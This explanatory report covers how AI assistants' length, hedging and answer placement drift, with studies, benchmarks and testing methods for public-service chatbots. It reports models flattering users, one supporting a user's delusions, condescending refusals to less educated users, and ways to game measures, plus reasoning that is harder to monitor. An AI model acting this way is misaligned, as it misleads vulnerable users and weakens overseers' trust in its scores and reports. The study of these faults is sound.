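This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose two replies state a deadline equally well, but one is 100 words longer, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score the longer reply about 0.41 higher. A model trained to maximize this score will tend to write the longer reply every time, not 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

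Raters may well prefer longer answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but didn't help them judge whether it was right. Raters also have no form to send, so padding wastes only a few seconds of their time.

Training can reward caution in a similar way, because a needless disclaimer may look like a smaller fault than a wrong answer. But it does not always make models more cautious. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models fell back on noncommittal language, and other research in which they sounded decisive instead of expressing uncertainty. A model could do both, adding general disclaimers to its replies while stating doubtful claims firmly.

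In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering and too ready to agree with users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Results from automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Flattery affects tone and content more than length or order, but a benefits team that relied on satisfaction ratings could make the same mistake.

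Developers can correct a bias towards length by showing raters pairs of similar length, telling raters to ignore length, or subtracting a penalty from the score for every word. In the example above, a penalty of about 0.004 per word would cancel the advantage of the extra 100 words, but it would also take about 0.1 off the score of a reply that included the 24-word rule on late requests. Unless raters valued the rule at more than that, training would favour replies that left it out. Raters who pictured a claimant with three weeks to spare might see little value in the rule.

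### Four OpenAI models on the same benchmark

Majithia and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on questions about British government services. The table shows how many more claims each model made than the reference answer, and its mean F1, the benchmark's accuracy score, with and without example answers in the prompt.

| Model | Extra claims, no examples | Mean F1, no examples | Extra claims, with examples | Mean F1, with examples |
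|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +8.5 | 0.79 | +8.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.5 | 0.79 | +7.7 | 0.80 |
| o3 | +14.0 | 0.81 | +15.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | +14.2 | 0.81 | +12.5 | 0.82 |

Without examples, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and made almost seven more claims per reply. A team that chose models by accuracy alone would switch to GPT-5.2 and give its users much more to read.

The gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Each model answered 500 questions, and the difference in mean F1 is 0.023, with a standard error of about 0.020 if the two sets of scores are independent. F1 can also rise when an answer merely repeats facts.

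The models differ in more than age. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week of April 2025, but o3, which unlike GPT-4.1 reasons before it replies, made nearly twice as many extra claims. Longer answers were not always more accurate. With examples in the prompt, o3 made the most claims of the four models and had the lowest score.

### Vanishing medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' replies to medical questions included a disclaimer such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Between February and April 2025, they put 500 questions drawn from common internet searches to 17 models released since 2022, asking each question three times.

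| Year of release | Models tested | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages make the decline look steadier than it was. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies and accounts for most of the 2024 figure. The other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3%, so most models had almost stopped using disclaimers by then. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

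Comparisons within one company's models avoid some of these problems and also show a fall in disclaimers. The share of replies with them dropped from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 2.1% of replies, far fewer than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret medical images. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 11.7% of its replies about mammograms, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. A team that recorded only the name "GPT-4o" would not have known that anything had changed. It could have avoided the change for a while by pinning its assistant to one dated version.

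The study cannot show whether the change was deliberate or unintended, because the companies do not publish enough about how they train their models. It also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. By that rule, the opening of the buried reply about the refused disability benefit would count as a disclaimer, but its closing suggestion to speak to an adviser would not. Newer models may have replaced disclaimers with another defensive hedge, advice to consult a professional.

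Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want disclaimers in every medical reply, adapted to how serious the case is. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers did not match the danger very well. They appeared in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety. Without such warnings, readers might even reach the answer sooner, but the study did not test how patients understood the replies. The decline also matters to public-service teams because a feature they rely on can almost disappear within six months, whether or not it was useful.

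### Replies that swell during a conversation

People often reveal their circumstances a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how models perform when information arrives this way, using more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. In each conversation, a language model playing the user gave one of 15 models at most one piece per message.

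When the models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation, their average performance was 39% lower than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces together in a list, they kept about 95% of their original performance. Splitting the instruction had therefore lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over the conversation.

The answers also grew longer with each attempt. The final answers were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to a complete instruction, perhaps partly because harder tasks took more attempts. Comparing only correct answers is fairer, and these were also longer after a gradual conversation. Programs were 27% longer, averaging 850 characters rather than 668, and database queries were 14% longer. The models solved fewer tasks in the gradual conversations, and probably the easier ones, which should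 have made the correct answers there shorter.

Laban and Hayashi's explanation is that models guess the missing details too early and then build on those guesses instead of discarding them. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the final fifth.

A benefits assistant could make the same mistake. A claimant may begin with "they stopped my PIP", give the date of the letter in the next message and mention a hospital stay in the one after. If the assistant adds a paragraph to its old answer each time, the deadline will be surrounded by advice that no longer applies. The model may also overlook facts from the middle of the conversation. In summaries that models wrote after eight rounds of new documents, 20% of citations were to documents from the last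 round, but only 8% were to documents from the second or third round.

Repeating what the user has said helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the information gradually and 65.3 when every message repeated all the earlier information. It scored 76.6 when a final message restated everything, but 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at the start. An assistant may therefore do better to collect the claimant's facts and write a fresh answer from them than to keep extending the old one.

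Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack ability, and report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Newer assistants may therefore drift less than Laban and Hayashi's results suggest. Those results also come mostly from code, calculations and summaries, so they do not show how much longer an answer about benefits would get.

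### How emotional conversations change a model's character

A distressed person may tell an assistant about their fears as well as their claim. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how such conversations affect the character a model adopts, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, both when it answered questions as itself and when it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its normal character.

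They then had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, each lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their normal character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so the change did not simply build up over time. The same content explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Emotional disclosures tended to draw the models away from their normal character, while practical questions kept them close to it. Claimants often combine the two, as in "I'm terrified of losing my flat, so where do I send the form?" The study does not show which part of such a message would have more influence.

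Some of the results were alarming. In one conversation, a simulated user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people. Qwen wrote "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, a user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, then stopped hedging and began to support the user's delusions. By then the content of its replies had changed as well as their manner.

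Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum allowed position. The formula changes nothing unless the position is below the minimum, in which case it adds just enough of *v* to bring the activations back to the minimum. In tests with prompts that gave the model a role in order to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A government that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations, so it would depend on the supplier to apply the cap.

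Lu and colleagues did not measure length, hedging or answer placement, so their results do not show that a deadline would appear later in the reply when a user is upset. None of the three models was among the most advanced, and none had a system prompt, which a public-service assistant would have.

### Different answers for anxious users

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) provides more direct evidence that anxious wording changes how a model answers. The researchers asked four models what words such as "rare" and "common" meant when used to describe a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the question sounded anxious, and counted how often each model failed to give a number.

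| Model | No number, calm question | No number, anxious question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 42.8% |

The figures for calm questions are calculated from the overall rates by assuming that half the questions sounded anxious, an assumption that fits the published confidence intervals. Grok and Claude changed the most. Claude was more than twice as likely to leave out the number when the question sounded anxious.

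Anxious wording also made replies 69% longer. The same increase would lengthen the 138-word direct reply about the refused benefit to 233 words, the length of the buried reply. The longer replies scored as slightly easier to read on a readability formula.

Some of these changes may be reasonable, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that they could reflect useful adaptation. A frightened person may want an explanation and some reassurance as well as a number, but a reply can add these without leaving out the number. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and ran the tests in March 2025, so real patients using current models may see a smaller or larger difference.

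### Different answers for less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models respond differently to people with less education or weaker English. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user.

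On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education or weaker English than they were without a user biography. The drop was largest for users with both. On the science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

Claude refused to answer less educated users with weaker English almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, patronising or mocking. Some refusals imitated broken English. In others, Claude said the subject seemed to be outside the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other people.

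Most of these differences affect whether the answer is correct or whether the user gets one, rather than just its style, so a team that tested only manner would miss them. The imitation of broken English, however, is a change of manner. It shows a risk for teams that ask a model to adapt its language to the reader, because the model can respond to signs of limited education by caricaturing the reader's English instead of writing more clearly.

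Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated. Few people would start by telling a benefits assistant about their schooling, and the study did not test whether spelling mistakes or simple grammar have the same effect. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. A public-service team could easily run a more realistic test by writing the same question in fluent English, in hesitant English and as a panicked user might, then comparing its own assistant's replies.

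### Why a system prompt may not prevent drift

Stating the required manner in the system prompt, such as putting the deadline first, keeping the answer short and treating everyone alike, often helps, but it may not make the content of answers consistent. In a further experiment, Jackson and colleagues used the system prompt to require a single number, so the models could no longer leave it out. The number still depended on how the question sounded and how serious the condition was. It changed significantly in 33 of 40 combinations of model and probability word.

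The models in the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark were all asked for a concise response, yet the wordiest made about three times as many extra claims as the briefest. A team that changes models and keeps the same system prompt may therefore get much longer answers. A specific instruction, such as "state the deadline in the first sentence", leaves less room for variation than a general request to be concise.

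Instructions can also have less effect as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models drifted within a few turns from the character their system prompt had given them, because their attention to the prompt weakened as text accumulated. Repeating the instructions with each message might help, but a team would have to test this in long conversations.

Another option is to train the model to use the required manner, but the training may not carry over to new situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies how models function internally. It says that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

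In an Anthropic experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a particular test. Its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably, had effects that carried over further.

These findings concern harmful behaviour, so they only suggest what might happen with manner. If a team trained a model on 500 calm questions about refused benefits, the model might learn to put the deadline first in answers to similar questions, but not when someone asks about an eviction or writes in a panic. Tests on other calm questions about benefits would not reveal this problem. The habit might carry over better if the training also included the reason for putting deadlines first, but the team would need to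 test this on subjects and users that the training left out.

Developers may struggle to find out why a model's replies have changed. They can sometimes look for clues in its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A public-service team can still measure the replies, even if neither it nor the supplier can explain why they changed.

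## Writing and testing a requirement for manner

A team needs a written standard to notice when an assistant's replies have got worse. "Answers should be clear and concise" is too vague, because two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it passes. A testable requirement specifies who the readers are, which questions it covers, what limits the text must meet and what readers must be able to do after reading it. It also states how many failures are acceptable and when to test.

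### A sample requirement

The table shows a possible requirement for answering questions about a refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claim. The numbers are illustrative. A real team would set them with benefits advisers and people who have had a claim refused.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Audience | Adults in England or Wales whose PIP claim the DWP has refused, including people who read poorly and people in distress |
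| Questions | Any message that asks what to do about the refusal, at any point in a conversation |
| Limits on the text | The first 40 words tell the reader to ask the DWP to look at the decision again, and give the deadline and the date it runs from. The reply also covers late requests and the risk to an existing award. It contains no defensive hedges and at most three surplus claims. |
| Result for readers | At least 81% of readers can say what to send and the last day it can arrive. People who read poorly must reach the same figure as a separate group. |
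| Tolerance | Up to 5% of replies may break a limit on the text, but none may leave out the deadline. |
| Schedule | The team checks the text weekly and before any change of model or prompt. It tests readers before launch and before any change of model. |

The direct reply in the earlier example meets the limit on position. The buried reply breaks it and contains two defensive hedges.

When a reply opens with an emergency number because someone may be in danger, the 40-word count should start after that number.

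The requirement sets no reading grade because, in the Readability Study, lowering the grade alone made no detectable difference to what people knew. It tolerates some failures because models vary their wording at random. The ban on leaving out the deadline is hard to verify by sampling, because even if 400 sampled replies all include it, up to about 0.7% of all replies could still lack it.

### Measuring the text

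To measure position, a person or a language model marks the decision-critical statement, and a program counts the words before it. Counting surplus claims takes more preparation. A benefits expert first lists the facts that a reply to this question must contain and those it may contain. Any other claim is surplus, and so is a repeated fact. The checker should tick off each required fact only once, so that repeating the deadline can't make up for a missing rule, as it could in the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark.

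The checker can apply the earlier editing test to hedges. A hedge fails if removing it would neither make the sentence false nor change what any reader does.

Health writers already use two scoring tools for leaflets and web pages. With the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a reviewer agrees or disagrees with a list of statements, for example that the material uses everyday language and identifies at least one action. The result is one percentage for how easy the material is to understand and another for how easy it is to act on. The Clear Communication Index, a checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), includes a question on whether the main message comes at the beginning and has a pass mark of 90 out of 100.

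All five measures have gaps, and a developer could exploit each of them.

| Measure | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the deadline | Whether readers understand the deadline | Open with "Deadline: one month" and explain it ten lines later |
| Surplus claims | Long-winded wording of necessary facts | Pack several claims into one sentence so that the checker counts only one |
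| Defensive hedges | False certainty where a hedge is needed | Reword "this is not legal advice" until the checker no longer recognises it |
| PEMAT | Whether the facts are correct and the most urgent one comes first | Add headings and a summary, which earn credit but make the reply longer |
| CDC Clear Communication Index | Whether the main message is the one this reader needs | Put "You can challenge this decision" at the top and treat it as the main message |

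If developers train a model to score well on a measure, it may learn to raise its score without improving its replies, even if nobody intends this. A team can guard against this by keeping some measures out of training and by testing whether replies with better scores also work better for readers.

### Model judges and HealthBench

People cannot read thousands of replies a week, so developers often use a language model as a judge. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI built with 262 doctors, the doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria across 5,000 conversations, and a model judges whether each reply meets the criteria for its conversation. Only 8% of the criteria concern the quality of communication, compared with 39% for completeness and 33% for accuracy, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test. About a fifth of the conversations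 test how a model responds to uncertainty.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points, with a minimum of zero. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) print several examples from a test of their own company's medical assistant. In one, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The assistant earns five points for hedging and five for recommending professional advice. The hedge is justified, since nobody could diagnose the headache from so little information. But the recommendation earns full marks even though the printed part of the reply mentions only "a healthcare professional", without saying which kind to see or how soon.

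HealthBench can also test placement. For a patient who is bleeding dangerously, a reply earns ten points if its first one or two sentences tell the user to call for help. The weakness is that points for other qualities can make up for poor placement. In another example, a clinician asks about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen is falling. The reply gets none of the five points for putting an emergency referral early but all five for relevance, so it scores 0.5. A public-service team should not let relevance make up for a deadline that appears too late in a reply, so the sample requirement applies each limit separately.

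#### Correcting for length

Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so they tend to score higher. OpenAI now corrects for this. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length raised their scores. The correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged. On the main version of the test, a reply loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and gains 2.99 for every 500 below it.

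| Model | Average length in characters | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score of the five before the correction and the lowest after it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reversal for a medical model on the harder version of the test. KMed-31B scored 25.25 after the correction, behind Claude Opus 5 at 31.97 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.21. Its replies averaged about 4,100 characters, which implies a score of about 41.7 before the correction, higher than the other two models' scores.

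The correction reduces the benefit of padding, but it does not distinguish padding from necessary facts. Cutting the rule on late requests (24 words) from the direct reply would remove about 118 characters and add 0.7 points. If no criterion covered late requests, the reply would score higher without the rule. A list of required facts prevents this, which is why the sample requirement limits surplus claims rather than characters.

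#### Checking the judge

A score also depends on the judge. When Inspect Evals ran the full test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's original results, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. The different judge may explain the higher score, though the two versions of the test could differ in other ways. A team should keep the same judge from week to week. If it has to change judges, it can score a batch of old replies with both to see how much the scores differ.

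The judge's instructions matter too. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants that talk to patients, a judge gives the lowest score for conversation if replies are consistently "excessively verbose to the point of obscuring key information". This comes close to what a benefits team needs, but the judge considers the whole conversation and gives four out of five when there is too little to assess. A team that tested one question at a time could therefore get good scores that don't reflect the manner of the answers.

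Even an accurate judge can give a misleading failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of replies break a limit, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the bad replies and 95% of the good ones. It will then mark 9.5% of replies as failures, and half of those will actually be good. Before relying on a judge, a team should have people label a few hundred replies without seeing its verdicts, then compare the labels with the verdicts to correct the rate.

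### How regulators test leaflets and labels

Medicine regulators have tested official texts on readers for years. European Union law requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet in each medicine's packet, to make sure it is "legible, clear and easy to use". In *User test*, a presentation from Sweden's medicines regulator, Sherwood describes the users' task as "find, understand, act".

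The European Commission's 2009 guideline on leaflets gives one way to test this. Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, has republished the guideline, and the details here come from AKPPM's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025). The test works as follows:

1. The company recruits people who might use the medicine. It tries to include people who find written information difficult or do not use documents at work, and excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists.
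2. An interviewer tries the questions on three to six people.
3. Ten new participants each answer about 12 to 15 questions with the leaflet in front of them. The questions come in random order and use different words from the leaflet, so participants can't just match phrases. Where appropriate, they answer in their own words.
4. The company revises the leaflet and repeats the test on new people until ten participants give satisfactory results. It then tests the final version on ten more.

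A leaflet passes if 90% of participants find each piece of information and 90% of those show that they understand it, so 81% (0.9 × 0.9) must do both. With 20 participants, that is 16.2 people, which the guideline rounds down to 16. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a high score on an easy question can't offset a low score on a warning.

The rule against averaging suits a public-service assistant. If every claimant knew that a challenge was free but only half knew the deadline, an average of 75% would hide the poor result on the deadline, which matters more.

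Passing the test does not guarantee a good leaflet. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission still criticised leaflets for their length and warned that everyday wording from a tested version can get lost in translation. An assistant that passed a test in English could lose its everyday wording in the same way when it answers in Spanish. Mondaq explains that a reform will replace the directive behind the test. The new legislation applies from 2028, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

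#### Label tests in the United States

The FDA sometimes requires companies to test the labels of nonprescription medicines. Its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies choose the most important messages in advance and set a target for each according to the medical consequences of misunderstanding it. The lower end of the observed score's 95% confidence interval must be above the target.

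The FDA also wants studies to include enough participants with low literacy that researchers can report that group's results separately. It recommends measuring literacy with a reading test, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute. An interviewer can ask the questions aloud, so that someone who understands the label doesn't fail because they misread a question.

Much of the FDA's guidance on questions would also suit tests of an assistant. Participants should apply the label to a case, such as working out a dose for a child of a given weight. If a question has only two possible answers, the interviewer should ask for a reason, since half of those who guess will be right. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a choice, because people who don't know the answer may pick it as the responsible thing to say. "Speak to an adviser" would cause the same problem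 in a test about benefits.

A good question for the PIP example would be: "Sam's decision letter is dated 3 March and arrived on 10 March. What is the last day the form can reach the DWP?" This would catch readers who remember "one month" but count from the wrong day.

The FDA states plainly that such tests don't predict what people will do, and uses separate studies for that.

### How many readers a test needs

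Twenty people are enough to find a serious fault in a leaflet, but too few to measure how well it works. If 16 out of 20 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If only 70% of all readers would answer a question correctly, there is still a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 will. A team that tested the same text on three separate panels would then have a 56% chance of passing at least once. Teams should therefore report every panel, including those that failed.

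Small panels can also reject good texts. A text that exactly meets the 81% standard would score below 16 about a third of the time.

The FDA's approach guards against accepting a weak text by luck, but it takes more people. With a target of 81%, even 19 correct answers out of 20 would fail, because the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 76%. For an 80% chance of passing, a team would need about 130 participants if 90% of all potential readers would answer correctly, and about 700 if only 85% would. People who read poorly need a separate sample, because even a large sample of confident readers cannot show how well poor readers would do.

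Comparing two versions of an assistant takes larger samples still, because both results are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of readers who answer correctly with each version. For a fall from 81% to 71%, the formula gives about 280 readers per version. Detecting a five-point fall would require more than 1,000 per version. With 20 per version, a team would detect the ten-point fall about 11% of the time.

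Because an assistant's replies vary, showing the same reply to all 280 readers would show little beyond how well that reply works. A better test would collect 280 replies from each version and show each reader a different one. This would measure the average across replies, and the text measures can then help find individual replies that break the limits.

### The planned HARP experiment

None of the reader studies so far tested how the length of a live chatbot's replies, varied separately from their wording, affects what people understand. A planned experiment would do this. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets researchers control a live chatbot's prompt and the length and tone of its replies. The platform can also show surveys at chosen moments and record how long people take to write a message, where they pause and what they delete.

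In the experiment, participants will look for information from a product requirements document, which sets out what a product has to do. Each person will get one of six combinations of reply length (short, medium or long) and intended reader (developers or laypeople). They will then answer questions on what they remember and understand. The team had not begun collecting data when it presented the design in July 2026.

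The design can separate the effect of length from that of technical language. It can also show whether the two interact, for example if long replies cause trouble only when they are technical. Both comparisons use the same participants, which saves money. With 840 people, 280 would see each length and 420 would see each kind of language.

The researchers will need to check that the short and long replies contain the same necessary facts, because a live model told to be brief might leave some out, and a low score would then reflect missing content. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that typing speed varies greatly between people, so a long pause is weak evidence of confusion.

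The planned experiment does not vary hedging or answer placement, and reading about a product is far less stressful than reading about a refused benefit. But a benefits team could copy the design, replacing the product document with an invented decision letter and putting the deadline in the first or last sentence.

### Simulated and distressed readers

Simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in Bean and colleagues' study, so a language model is unlikely to be a good substitute for the 560 readers. A model usually processes the whole reply, but a person may close the app after two sentences, have trouble seeing the text, or hope that the deadline applies to someone else.

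Simulated readers can still save time before a human test. If a model given only the reply cannot work out the deadline, the reply probably has a fault, and the team should fix it before recruiting anyone. A correct answer from the model is much weaker evidence that people will understand the reply.

Testing people in distress raises an ethical problem, because a participant who misunderstands a real deadline could lose money. The safest participants are people who had a benefit refused some time ago and no longer have a deadline to meet. They know how it felt to get the refusal letter, and they can take the test with an invented letter. The test may still bring back bad memories, so researchers should warn them, let them stop without losing their payment and have an adviser available. These participants will probably be calmer than they were on the day of the refusal, so the test may underestimate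 how many people struggle.

Researchers can also put volunteers under mild stress before they read a reply, as in the laboratory experiments described earlier, but a speech to a panel lasts only minutes, far less time than a loss of income.

Researchers could recruit real claimants through an advice service. The claimant reads a reply, explains what they would do next and then sees an adviser, who corrects any mistake before they leave. This protects the claimant, but the study can then measure only understanding, because the adviser has changed what the claimant will do.

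A person in a panic may agree to anything they think they must accept to get an answer. An assistant should therefore answer first and invite them to take part in research later, perhaps the next week. The team should also compare only versions that it has reason to believe are equally safe. Once calm readers have done clearly worse with a buried deadline, it would be wrong to give that version to real claimants to see how many miss the deadline.

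A team could measure action by releasing an improved version to different groups of users at different times and comparing how many requests from each group reach the DWP within the month. Fishbane and colleagues took a similar approach with New York's court summonses. Officials would need a lawful way to link records or publish totals. No user would have to receive a reply the team believed was worse than the current one.

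### Setting a drift alarm

Reader tests are too slow and expensive to run every week, so a team also needs an automatic check on the text of the replies. The team can put the same questions to the assistant each week and count the replies that break a limit. Keeping the questions fixed means that a change in what the public asks won't be mistaken for drift in the assistant's replies. It also lets the team test subjects that too few people ask about each week. GOV.UK Chat received about 2,100 questions a week across all subjects in its first seven weeks in the app, and probably few of them concerned a refused PIP claim.

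Suppose the set produces 400 replies a week and 5% normally fail, which makes 20. By chance, the count will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4:

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 failures. Chance alone would trigger it about once in nine years. If a model update doubled the true failure rate to 10%, the alarm would have an 86% chance of going off in the first week.

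A slow decline could stay below that threshold for a long time. If the failure rate rose to 7%, or 28 replies a week, the alarm would have only about a 14% chance of going off in any given week. To catch such changes, the team can keep a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's failures − 24)

At the normal rate of 20 failures, the total stays close to zero. At 28, it grows by about four a week, so an alarm set at 12 would usually go off within about a month.

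An average can hide a problem that affects only some users. Suppose 40 of 400 test questions sound panicked, and the failure rate for those 40 rises from 5% to 30% while the rate for the rest stays at 5%. The overall rate rises only to 7.5%, but failures among the panicked questions rise from two to 12, which a separate alarm for that group would catch. The test set should also include hesitant English and questions that come late in a long conversation, because models have changed their answers under both conditions.

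The team should also sample live replies, because the public will ask things that no fixed set includes. A rise in users asking for information that the previous reply contained, such as a deadline, suggests that people are missing the answer. This measure leaves out users who missed the answer and closed the app.

OpenAI already monitors replies on a far larger scale, but for factual errors. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one possible error fell by 71% in two months. The company gives no similar figure for length, hedging or answer placement. It judges communication by doctors' ratings, which can't show what patients understood.

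When an alarm goes off, someone should first read the failing replies, because the judge may have scored them wrongly. If the replies really have changed, the team can return to the previous version of the model or prompt and test the new one with readers before trying it again. The team should keep a tested version available so that it can switch back quickly.

### What GOV.UK Chat could add

The Government Digital Service lists six criteria for GOV.UK Chat: groundedness (keeping to the retrieved guidance), relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. Comprehension and length are not on the list. Each round of changes is meant to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. A new version that covered a few more details in twice as many words could therefore count as an improvement, because it would score higher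 on completeness and might score no lower on the other criteria.

The system prompt specifies GOV.UK style, but unless the team measures length or answer placement, it may not notice when a new model stops following that instruction.

The team already has most of what it needs to test manner, including the timed usability tests from its web pilot. A short time in these tests can mean that someone found the answer quickly or that they stopped too soon. Asking "What would you do next, and by when?" after each task would distinguish the two. If 80 of the 99 participants had answered correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 72% to 87%. That would be a useful first estimate, but a second test of the same size would detect a ten-point fall only about 38% of the time.

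The Government Digital Service also scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers in the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app study. If it has kept these answers, it could measure the surplus claims, defensive hedges and position of the main answer in each. This would give it a baseline without recruiting anyone.

Manner would fit most easily under reliability, which the team defines as "consistent performance and answers". Automated monitoring of the live service already flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, and the team could extend it to flag deadlines that appear late in an answer. The team built the system so that it can switch to new models as they become available, and each switch would be the right time to repeat the reader test.

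## Who is answerable for manner, and by what rules

Repeating a reader test every time the model changes protects claimants only if someone has the authority to stop a change that fails the test. Several organisations shape an assistant's replies, and few people who need help can tell them apart. When the Government Digital Service published the results of its pilots, one person used the comments to ask for a letter about a payment for their children and another asked about a council tax discount, though the team runs neither service.

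### Who can change a reply

Four organisations affect how GOV.UK Chat answers a question about a refused disability benefit.

| Organisation | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which develops the Claude models | The model's habits, through training | Its own tests of the model |
| Amazon, whose Bedrock platform hosts the models | Which versions the team can use, and for how long | How the platform is running |
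| Government Digital Service | The choice of model, the system prompt, the search for guidance, the filters and the date of release | Questions, replies and its own test results |
| Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | The guidance on its benefits and the wording of its decision letters | When a form arrives, and what callers ask its helpline |

Amazon also supplies Titan, the model that matches questions to guidance, so it can affect which caveats reach Claude in the first place.

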